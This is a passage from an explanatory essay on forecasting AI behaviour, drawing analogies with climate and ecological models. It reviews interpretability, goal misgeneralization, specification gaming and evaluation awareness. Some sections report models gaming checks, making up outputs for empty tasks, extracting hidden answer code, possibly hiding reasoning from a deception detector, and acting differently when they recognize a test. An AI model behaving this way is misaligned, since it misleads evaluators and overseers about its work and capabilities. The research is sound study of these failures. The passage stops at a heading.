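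Disabling attention lowered accuracy on familiar brackets by only 0.6 percent on average, but it often changed behaviour on the omitted ones substantially. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others. If disabling a part has little effect in ordinary tests, that is therefore weak evidence that the part is unimportant.

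### Arithmetic written in words

Both studies leave open whether the approach works across larger language models. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of them, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. The models attempted sums written in numerals, such as 44 + 22, and the same sums written out in English, Spanish and Italian. Median accuracy was 87 percent with numerals, 36 percent in English, 18 percent in Spanish and 7 percent in Italian.

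The researchers looked for each model's arithmetic circuit, the set of internal parts it uses for the task. They estimated how much each unit contributed to the difference between the answers to pairs of problems such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and took the top 1 percent of units as the circuit. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their numeral circuit also did better in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and a statistically insignificant 0.47 for Italian.

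The circuit also helped to predict individual answers. When a model barely used its numeral circuit on a problem written in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. It was more likely to be right when it used the circuit, but could still fail for other reasons.

On one of the models, de Varda and colleagues compared the circuit signal with a simpler one, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities. In English, the two explained similar shares of the variation in correctness, 11.0 percent for the circuit and 11.9 percent for the spread. The spread explained clearly more in Spanish (20.4 against 5.3 percent) and Italian (11.1 against 6.0 percent). The circuit still added some information in all three languages, and it matched or beat probes trained on numeral problems.

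The results of De Varda and colleagues are weaker support than those of Huang and colleagues, whose method usually predicted better than confidence did on changed inputs. This may be because the mechanisms Huang and colleagues used included named variables and a rule that combined them. De Varda and colleagues identified only which units were active, and say they can't infer what those units compute.

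Harder mathematics may be a better test. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, proposed a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will also solve altered versions of it. On a sample of the problems, a probe reached 58 percent accuracy and a classifier using the model's confidence reached 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Neither method relies on an identified mechanism, so their scores are a modest baseline for methods that do.

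### Explanations that fail on changed inputs

Earlier work had already found explanations that held less well when the inputs changed. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. It traced this ability to a small set of components, some of which partly represented an answer's position in the list. A much-simplified version of these components worked as well as the original with ordinary labels, but the explanation covered only part of what the components did when the researchers randomized the labels.

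The simplified version matched the network on familiar questions because the second answer was always labelled B, so a description based on either position or letter would have passed the test. Similarly, CO2 and sea temperature rose together in the training data for the learned climate models.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small networks to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket. They then simplified the values that steer attention, as researchers often do to make them interpretable. With as few as four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original still predicted almost every closing bracket correctly, but the simplified network often made different predictions.

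A different simplification erred in the other direction and would have led someone to overestimate the real network. Friedman and colleagues made the network attend only to the most relevant token. This barely changed its predictions except on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, where the simplified network did slightly better than the original.

Researchers have more recently tested whether a task has a single mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task in three language models. They tested each circuit by disabling the rest of the model and measuring how much of its performance remained. In 43 of 136 pairs of versions, each circuit also worked on the other version. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

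One task lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The task is the same to a human reader, but the model seems to handle the two kinds of question at least partly differently.

Different circuits can also perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits contained different connections but worked on one another's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of their performance.

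In the plant example, many curves fitted the record but gave different forecasts at 33 °C. Bayat Makou and colleagues found many circuits that fitted and gave the same forecasts, so it didn't matter which one the researcher found. Rai and colleagues found circuits that fitted one version of a task and failed on another. A researcher can't tell which of these situations applies from a good match on familiar inputs, and so must also test the circuit on changed inputs.

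### Sparse autoencoders

The studies above begin with a task, but researchers can also look for a network's parts without choosing one first, by using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active. Many hoped these features would provide a reliable list of parts for explaining any behaviour.

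In March 2025, Google DeepMind said it was giving this research lower priority. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher critical of the field, writes that DeepMind did so because the results had been disappointing and the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Li and colleagues cite DeepMind's report among cases in which interpretability methods failed to carry over to new kinds of data. They also cite evidence that the features depend heavily on the data used to train the autoencoder.

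*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, 2026) later found a similar weakness in using features to change behaviour. It identified 3,695 features associated with hazards in a language model, but adjusting the model through such features corrected none of its errors, even though simple probes on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of 0.98.

These results count against sparse autoencoders more than against process-based prediction. Researchers label a feature by observing which texts it is active on, so until someone intervenes on the feature, its label is as correlational as a probe. Probes also have trouble with unfamiliar inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggled with long texts and multi-turn conversations, much as language models themselves do. A probe that outperforms an autoencoder may therefore still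 be unreliable on inputs unlike its training data.

### The right level of description

Hendrycks objects to the bottom-up approach as well as to particular tools. He argues that researchers should study complex systems from the top down, starting with large-scale patterns. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule of air, and psychologists don't explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. He sees no reason to expect a bottom-up account of a large network to be feasible either.

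Hendrycks also argues that any explanation short enough for a person to use must omit most of the detail in a model. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a usable explanation might fill a paragraph. The omitted detail includes rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones. He prefers representation engineering, which identifies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons at once.

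The comparison with meteorology supports only part of this conclusion. The lesson from climate and ecology doesn't depend on describing a system at its lowest level. Weather and climate models don't track molecules, but they are process-based because they calculate how air, water and energy move between large boxes. PHENOFIT, one of the tree models, works at the level of leaves, flowers and fruit.

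Mechanistic interpretability doesn't have to work at that level either. Huang and colleagues used a few variables to describe how a network of 8 billion weights does the price task, and each variable was a pattern across many activations. This is close to the level Hendrycks recommends. The main difference is that Huang and colleagues also proposed how the variables combine to produce an answer.

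Researchers still dispute whether a few intermediate variables can capture enough of a network's behaviour. In a climate model, the energy budget limits the error that a poor cloud formula can add to a forecast of global temperature. We know of no similar limit for a network, so an omitted detail might make no difference on a million inputs and still reverse the answer on the next.

The compression argument is therefore strongest for questions about all possible inputs, such as whether a model will ever help someone make a weapon, and weaker for narrower questions. A description of how a network compares prices can be useful without explaining how the network writes poetry, just as PHENOFIT can be useful without modelling a tree's bark.

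### How much of a mechanism is fitted

A description of a mechanism that researchers have checked only on familiar inputs is partly a fitted model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly treats interpretability methods as simplified stand-ins for the network, and measures a circuit's error by how far its outputs under interventions differ from those of the full network. Like the error of a fitted curve, this error depends on the inputs used for the comparison.

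In the price task, the rule with two checks came from earlier research, but the activations that carry each check were fitted by gradient descent on familiar examples. This resembles the fitted versions of the tree models, which still predicted well in old climates, so fitting the location of a variable needn't ruin a forecast.

The tree models' equations had stronger support, though, including experiments under extreme conditions. Researchers who propose a rule for a network have often studied the network only on the kind of input the rule has to explain. De Varda and colleagues' circuits don't include a rule, and Li and colleagues' attention heads sometimes work against the rule they predict. So "mechanistic" research includes models at both ends of the range from correlative to process-based.

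Interventions provide evidence that ordinary observation can't. Swapping one check while leaving the other alone separates variables that usually change together, much as the artificial climate runs separated CO2 from sea temperature. But the swapped values still come from familiar inputs. Huang and colleagues used prices from 0 to 20. One network might compare the numbers, while another has memorized which of any two numbers up to 20 is larger. The two could give the same results in every swap but differ on an item costing 35.

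*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a similar case in machine translation, where a model's choice of grammatical gender may depend on gender directly or on a person's profession. The paper argues that researchers can reproduce the evidence for both interpretations, and can decide between them only by testing where their predictions differ on unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers who study networks have an advantage over climate scientists and ecologists because they can test a new input, such as an item costing 35, immediately, without waiting for 2080 or searching for fossil pollen. But they still have to think of the inputs that matter, including those from real use, which some models may represent internally as different from tests. Each new kind of input for which a description correctly predicts the network's behaviour makes that description less dependent on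 the original record.

For unanticipated inputs, a known mechanism may be most useful as a warning, like the "no prediction" that Fitzpatrick and Hargrove wanted from species models. De Varda and colleagues' circuits could provide such a warning for sums written in words. A user has good reason to expect a wrong answer when the model doesn't use its numeral circuit, though the answer still needs checking when it does.

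## What changes when the system is a product of optimization

Carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation because of its molecular structure, and nothing selected it for doing so. A beech tree tolerates frost because less tolerant trees left fewer descendants, and a trained network has its present weights because they gave a lower error than earlier ones. In both cases, optimization kept whatever improved a score, which was reproductive success for the tree and, for the network, accuracy on the training data or another measure that its developers chose.

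The climate isn't optimized for anything, so climate science is little help in judging how optimization affects a forecast. Ecology and economics are more useful, because organisms and people change what they do when conditions change.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

When two solutions have the same score, optimizing the score gives no reason to prefer either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many solutions that do equally well on ordinary test data. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic:

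change in infections per day = β × infected × susceptible share − infected/D

Here β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and we can estimate only this difference from the case counts. If it is 0.2 per day, the counts fit both a disease with β = 0.3 that lasts 10 days and one with β = 0.7 that lasts 2 days. In the model, about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and less than 5 percent at the peak of the second.

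Although this process-based model has the right equations, its forecast fails for the same reason as the forecast from the plant model with the unmeasured peak. But an epidemic has one true value of D, which epidemiologists can estimate by studying patients. Training on one dataset can produce many different networks, and nobody can examine the resulting network until training is finished.

To see how much such networks differ, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network on the same data with the same procedure. They changed only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They tested the copies on ordinary images, badly corrupted images, and photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

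| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its score on corrupted ones. But pixelation lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 points, far more than the spread between copies. Someone who had tested a few copies on pixelated images could have predicted the next one's accuracy to within about five points.

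Individual answers were harder to predict. Two copies disagreed on 16 percent of ordinary images and 51 percent of images with unusual settings, although some of this increase is inevitable when networks make more mistakes.

The differences can be larger for behaviour that the score ignores. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of a language network to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions were about equally good at the task, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgments. The researchers then measured how strongly each version associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who checked only the task scores would have had no reason to expect such a range.

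The bracket networks in the previous section, which scored alike and then followed different rules, are a more recent case. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tested whether a larger language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, relies on irrelevant details. It compared versions of the same physics problem that differed only in one such detail. In 12 of 35 sets of problems with an irrelevant variable, at least one version cut the probability of the correct answer by about 40 percent or more. This measure takes the worst result in each set, so chance fluctuations inflate it somewhat. Because the test covered only one trained model, it doesn't show whether a retrained copy would have the same weakness.

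### The agent that ran past the coin

Differences between copies at least warn a developer that training has left something undecided. Sometimes every copy goes wrong in the same way.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. This happened consistently across random seeds. The researchers call this behaviour goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its abilities but acts as if it had a different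 goal.

In the training levels, "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward, so the reward can't have determined which of them the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to favour a substitute goal that is easier to learn or gives more frequent feedback. They compare this with human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

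Forecasters can't easily predict which substitute a network will learn. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape, though nothing in the reward favoured colour. A forecaster could only have guessed this preference from experience with similar networks or from a theory of what such networks learn most easily.

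It is less clear how completely the agents ignored the coin, since an agent running to the right will often hit it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5 percent. It suggests the small difference might come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

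That finding limits the use of mechanisms as warnings. Trinh and Nguyen let their agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved its performance. But when its requests depended on its internal state, the agent asked only after making mistakes. If the network doesn't represent the coin, moving the coin produces no unusual activity to detect. A researcher who searched for a representation of the coin and found none would have had good reason to distrust the network, but would first have had to think of looking for one.

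The failure was easy to prevent once researchers knew its cause. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to train agents that could find coins anywhere. A designer can list the features that always occur together in a game with one coin, but nobody has such a list for the trillions of words used to train a language model.

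### When the mechanism itself changes

A small change to the training levels produced an agent that pursued something different. Anyone who used an accurate account of the first agent's mechanism to predict what the second would do would have been wrong. Ecologists have the same problem when a species evolves.

The plant in the running example stops growing at 35 °C. In hot years, plants with a higher limit would leave more seeds, and the population's limit would rise. Breeders estimate the change over one generation as

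change = heritability × S

where S is how far the average of the successful parents exceeds the average of the whole population. With a heritability of 0.3 and parents that tolerate 1 °C more than average, the limit rises by 0.3 °C per generation. After ten generations it would be 38 °C. If the whole decline in growth has shifted by the same amount, growth at 33 °C is now (38 − 33)/10 = 0.5, and the forecast of 0.2 is out of date.

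An annual weed can go through ten generations in ten years, while a tree that first bears seed at age 50 takes five centuries. A measured heat limit is therefore a much safer basis for forecasting beech in 2080 than for forecasting the weed. Slow reproduction can't fully explain why PHENOFIT and CASTANEA worked over 12,000 years, which is long enough for hundreds of tree generations. Perhaps the trees had less need to adapt because they could spread into regions with a suitable climate.

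People can adapt much faster. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships fitted to past economic data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because the data reflect decisions that people made under the old one. Suppose a shop cuts its prices by a fifth on one day each month, and its records show that customers buy twice as much that day. If the owner makes the discount permanent, sales probably won't double, because many customers had been waiting for the sale. Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and what limits their choices, in the hope that these stay the same when the policy changes.

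For neural networks, the counterpart of a policy is the way developers train them. A scaling law fitted to networks trained in one way may not hold after developers add a new training stage or change the reward. Findings about a circuit in last year's model may not hold either. This affects forecasts about the next model more than the tests in the previous section, where the weights stayed fixed.

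Critics of mechanistic safety research say it relies on two assumptions. The first is that networks will stay similar enough in structure for today's methods to keep working as AI systems become more capable. The second is that researchers can reliably extrapolate from a network's structure to its safety. These assumptions closely match two of the lesson's conditions, that the parts do not reorganize and that a process description still holds in the new regime.

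Even an unchanged network can become part of a different system. If a company connects a model to software that stores notes between tasks, some of the model's planning may take place through the notes, where even a reliable method for detecting planning in the model's activations can't find it. New architectures, including ones that AI systems design, could cause larger changes.

However, mechanistic research may need a weaker assumption than fixed structure. When Mamba, an architecture without explicit attention, appeared, researchers had to adapt their tools for attention-based models. They could do this because the two kinds of computation turned out to be mathematically related. Researchers can also examine each new network after training, which requires their methods to carry over but doesn't require the network to contain the particular mechanisms they found earlier.

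A developer who is still deciding whether to train a new network can't examine its mechanism, because it doesn't exist yet. A forecaster has to rely on whatever the old and new networks have in common, which may include the objective.

### Forecasting from the objective

Lucas's remedy has a counterpart in ecology called optimal foraging theory. Ecologists assume that selection has made an animal good at gathering energy, then work out what a good forager would do. They can then predict what the animal will do without relying on correlations in its past behaviour or an explanation of how its brain works.

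Suppose a bird eats two kinds of beetle. A large one provides 20 units of energy and takes 10 seconds to eat, while a small one provides 2 units and takes 5 seconds. If the bird finds a large beetle after every 90 seconds of searching, eating only large ones brings in 20/(90 + 10) = 0.2 units per second. Eating a small one brings in 2/5 = 0.4 units per second, so the bird should eat those too. If it finds a large one after every 30 seconds of searching, eating only large ones brings in 20/(30 + 10) = 0.5 units per second, and it should ignore small ones however common they are. A correlative model fitted when large beetles were scarce would predict that the bird still eats every beetle it meets when large ones are common.

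*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to language models. It gives the example of Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and finds them again months later. This suggests that the bird needs a good spatial memory, and in experiments it did better on memory tasks than related birds that depend less on buried seeds.

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues reasoned from this that the models should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. As a rough illustration, suppose a model is decoding a cipher, and its reading of the letters favours the correct word over a wrong one by 4 to 1. If the wrong word is ten times as common in that context, the combined odds are 4 to 10, so the wrong word becomes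 the more likely output. If the correct word is ten times as common, the odds are 40 to 1 in its favour.

The researchers tested this on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. It reversed a list of words correctly 97 percent of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53 percent when it was not.

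Rare tasks also caused errors. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it failed to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. The arithmetic is about equally hard, but the first formula is much more common on the internet.

A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had also trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. It was much better than earlier models at rare tasks and usually did about as well on them as on common ones. The gap between rare and common tasks reappeared when the tasks were harder, for example when o1 had to sort words that all began with the same letter into reverse alphabetical order.

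o1 also wrote more hidden reasoning for unlikely answers. For one pair of tasks, making acronyms from the first or second letters of words, its accuracy was nearly identical, at 100 and 99.9 percent, but the rarer task took far more reasoning.

So the forecast held after a substantial change in training, which a detailed account of GPT-4's circuits might not have done. However, it predicted only the direction of the effect. McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's good results to its training in reasoning and its remaining weaknesses to the next-word prediction it was probably also trained on. An explanation with two objectives can fit either a large effect or a small one. Developers have put much more training into reasoning since 2024, and the theory doesn't predict how much of the effect should remain in current models.

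Knowing the training objective also helps more with predicting where a model will do badly than with predicting what it will do instead. When GPT-4 had to decode a sentence in a rare version of the cipher, about something not having been planned from the beginning, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Next-word prediction helps explain why the answer was fluent and wrong, but nobody could have derived that particular sentence from it.

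A more serious limit is that an objective doesn't determine the solution. The CoinRun agents received reward only for the coin, so a forecast based on their objective would have predicted that they would go to it. That forecast was accurate in the training levels, where going right worked equally well, but it failed in the unfamiliar levels, where a forecast was most needed. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of this kind can be incomplete or misleading in biology too. They mention the human spine, which evolved in four-legged ancestors and causes back pain in people who walk upright, a problem that someone who knew only the spine's current function would not expect.

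Optimization can also find solutions that use components in ways the designer didn't intend. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a chip to distinguish two tones. Some sections of the resulting circuit had no wired connection to the path from input to output, but were essential because of electromagnetic effects between neighbouring components. An engineer who knew the objective and had the complete wiring diagram would still have misjudged which sections mattered.

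### When the score stops measuring the ability

Predicting a network's behavior from its training objective has to start with what training actually rewards, which may differ from what the developers wanted. For example, an exam meant to test knowledge also gives full marks to a student who copies the answer key.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) studied how often language models exploit such gaps. They define specification gaming as an action that scores highly on the evaluation but that the developers or users did not intend. In one of their eight settings, a model has several tasks to complete and can see that the checking program only tests the format of each answer. The file describing one task is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, made up a summary of the missing article and submitted it. In another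 setting, a customer-service model has to send every customer a link to rate its work. The researchers measured how much more often the model left out the link when the customer was angry.

The researchers found that all the leading models they tested exploited the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. To find out whether training was responsible, they compared four pairs of models in which the second was made by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the second model exploited the specification more often, by 32 to 170 percent. On average, the rate rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and by 43 percent in the others.

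This is roughly what a forecaster would expect from the objective, since most of this training rewarded correct results in mathematics and code. But some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also can't tell whether the models learned particular tricks or a general style of reasoning that leads to them. Telling a model not to use a specific exploit usually reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and developers can only do this for exploits they already know about.

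Specification gaming affects forecasts directly, because forecasters fit curves to test scores. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time (METR 2026). METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

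The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts. The figure with those attempts discarded comes from Buntz's (2026) report on METR's results, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
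| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks properly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts removes much of the evidence on long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

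*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR in November by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A climate scientist may struggle with sparse or faulty temperature records, but the atmosphere is under no pressure to produce a particular reading. Living things sometimes face such pressure. Some weeds in rice fields have come to look like rice because for generations farmers pulled up the ones they could recognize.

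Mechanistic interpretability could run into the same problem if developers used it as a training signal. Suppose they trained a network to keep the reading of a deceptive-reasoning detector low. Gradient descent would favour any change that lowered the reading. The network might stop reasoning deceptively, or the same reasoning might move to activations that the detector doesn't cover. The reading would be equally low in both cases, and the developers could not use tests of the detector from before this training to tell which had happened.

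## Systems that react to being measured

A network may behave differently in a test even if nobody has trained it on the test's results. A change in behaviour caused by measurement is called reactivity. Climate scientists don't have this problem, because a thermometer doesn't alter the climate. A forecast of warming may persuade people to emit less CO2, but it doesn't change how CO2 absorbs heat. Animals, however, do react to traps. Ecologists can often correct for this, but their correction relies on something that tests of networks lack.

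### Mice that avoid traps

Suppose 200 mice live in a wood, and an ecologist who doesn't know this wants to count them. On the first night her traps catch 100 mice, which she marks and releases. On the second night they catch 75, and 25 of these have marks. If marked and unmarked mice were equally easy to catch, the marked share of the second catch would match the marked share of the population:

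25/75 = 100/population

The estimate is therefore 100 × 75/25 = 300, but there are only 200 mice. It is too high because the traps caught half of the 100 unmarked mice but only a quarter of the 100 marked ones, which had learned to stay away. If the marked mice had instead come back for the bait and the traps had caught 75 of them, the estimate would have been too low, at 100 × 125/75, or about 167.

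The ecologist can avoid both errors by counting only first captures, of which there were 100 on the first night and 50 on the second. If the traps catch the same share of the unmarked mice each night, then

50/(population − 100) = 100/population

and the population is 100²/(100 − 50) = 200. This is correct however the marked mice behave, because the calculation doesn't use them. Otis and colleagues included such reactions in their statistical models of trapping data in 1978, with one capture rate for animals that have been in a trap before and another for those that haven't. The remedy has its own assumption. If rain on the second night had cut the catch of unmarked mice to 40, the estimate would have been 100²/(100 − 40), or about 167 again.

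### Why a network has no first capture

A mouse remembers the trap, but running a language model doesn't change its weights, so each test can start with an identical copy that has no memory of earlier tests. Each copy might therefore seem like a mouse that has never been trapped.

But it also removes the comparison the ecologist relied on. A mouse avoids traps because of its own experience, so she knows which mice have had a chance to react and can learn from the rest how unaffected mice behave. A network can recognize a test from cues in the input and from knowledge gained in training, which may include published descriptions of tests. Its first test can be as recognizable as its hundredth, so the testers have no earlier, unaffected results for comparison.

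The ecologist also had an easier quantity to estimate, because there are still 200 mice even if they become wary. Testers want to know how a network behaves, and a reaction to being tested would change that behavior.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six fairly small language models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their reasoning. A larger model then sorted the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion weights, over 90 percent of the reasons were about the prompt's format, such as a multiple-choice layout, or details that looked made up, such as a mock website. In the largest models, this share fell to about 60 percent, and about 35 percent of the reasons referred to a particular benchmark the model recalled or a purpose it inferred for the prompt.

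A model's explanation may not match the computation behind its answer, so Singh and Chaudhary also traced two models' classifications back to individual tokens. The most influential 5 percent of tokens accounted for about 70 percent of the signal in the smaller model and 45 percent in the larger one. This fits the explanations, since a few formatting marks can reveal layout but not purpose.

Removing obvious formatting would therefore probably not stop a large model from recognizing a test. But recognition doesn't by itself make a test misleading. Researchers have found that the ability to recognize a test (evaluation awareness), the tendency to mention it and a change in behaviour often don't occur together.

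### Can models tell a test from real use?

In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best AUC (0.5 would be guessing) was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). The figures come from *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the exercise with newer models.

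Their collection has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A question that brings out the ability in one model can work badly on another, so Li and colleagues chose the best combination of up to five questions for each model. Twelve models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

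Part of such a score can come from recognizing something other than a test. The researchers had six models judge real coding sessions in which the same six models had written the replies. All of the sessions were real use, so the judgments should not have depended on which model wrote the replies, but the choice of model accounted for 11 percent of the variation. Every judge found the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. A judge's score could therefore rise or fall depending on which models' sessions the researchers had collected.

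Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found a similar problem with format. They tested 37 openly available models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. On chat transcripts from the collection by Needham and colleagues, 24 of the 37 were better than chance at telling tests from real use, and the best had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for human readers. On prompts that varied format and purpose independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat, the best AUC fell to 0.62. One 9-billion-weight model dropped from 0.68 to 0.51, so it had mostly been recognizing the layout.

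A forecast depends on which of these a model detects. If a model reacts only to layout, it will react the same way when a student pastes in a multiple-choice homework question, so the test result will hold for that kind of real use. A model that detects the purpose of a prompt could respond differently to the student and the tester.

Researchers disagree about how recognition changes as models grow. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that it increased consistently with size in four model families. Nayan and colleagues found that ten times as many weights added only about 0.07 to the AUC, while training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17. The two studies measured different things, since the earlier one used a signal in the models' activations and the later one used their answers.

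### Models that mention the test

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the prompt looks like a test. Developers count these remarks because they are easy to find. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares the remarks with what could be detected inside six open models. The researchers collected 3,000 answers from each model to prompts from an honesty benchmark and had another model score them for signs of awareness. Depending on the model, 0.2 to 6.1 percent of the answers showed any sign.

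In all of these models, however, a simple probe could separate benchmark prompts from real conversations, with an AUC above 0.7 in the layer where it worked best. The probe did little to predict which answers would contain a remark. Its correlation with the scores stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction in the activations. Yet when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations toward the "test" side, remarks became more common in three of the four models they tried. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose by about 1.5 in one model and by 0.2 in another.

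The AUC of 0.7 is weaker evidence than the intervention result. It comes from the best of many layers, and benchmark prompts differ from ordinary conversations in topic, style and length. The researchers reduced the second problem by building the probe from pairs of prompts that differed only in wording about tests.

A model can also mention tests less often while getting better at recognizing them. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite measurements by the UK AI Security Institute of two successive Anthropic models.

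| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned the test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who counted only spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognized far fewer tests. The first row has a weakness too, because asking the model about tests may prompt a suspicion it did not have while working.

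Heidari and colleagues also cite a 2026 system card, one of the reports Anthropic publishes with new models. It says that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model's frequent remarks about being tested made the results unreliable. That decision was sensible, but the figures for the two Claude models suggest that the results would not have been reliable even if such remarks had been rare.

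The rate also depends heavily on the test. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports 10 to 15 percent in audits of its behaviour, while Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

### When the remarks appear in training

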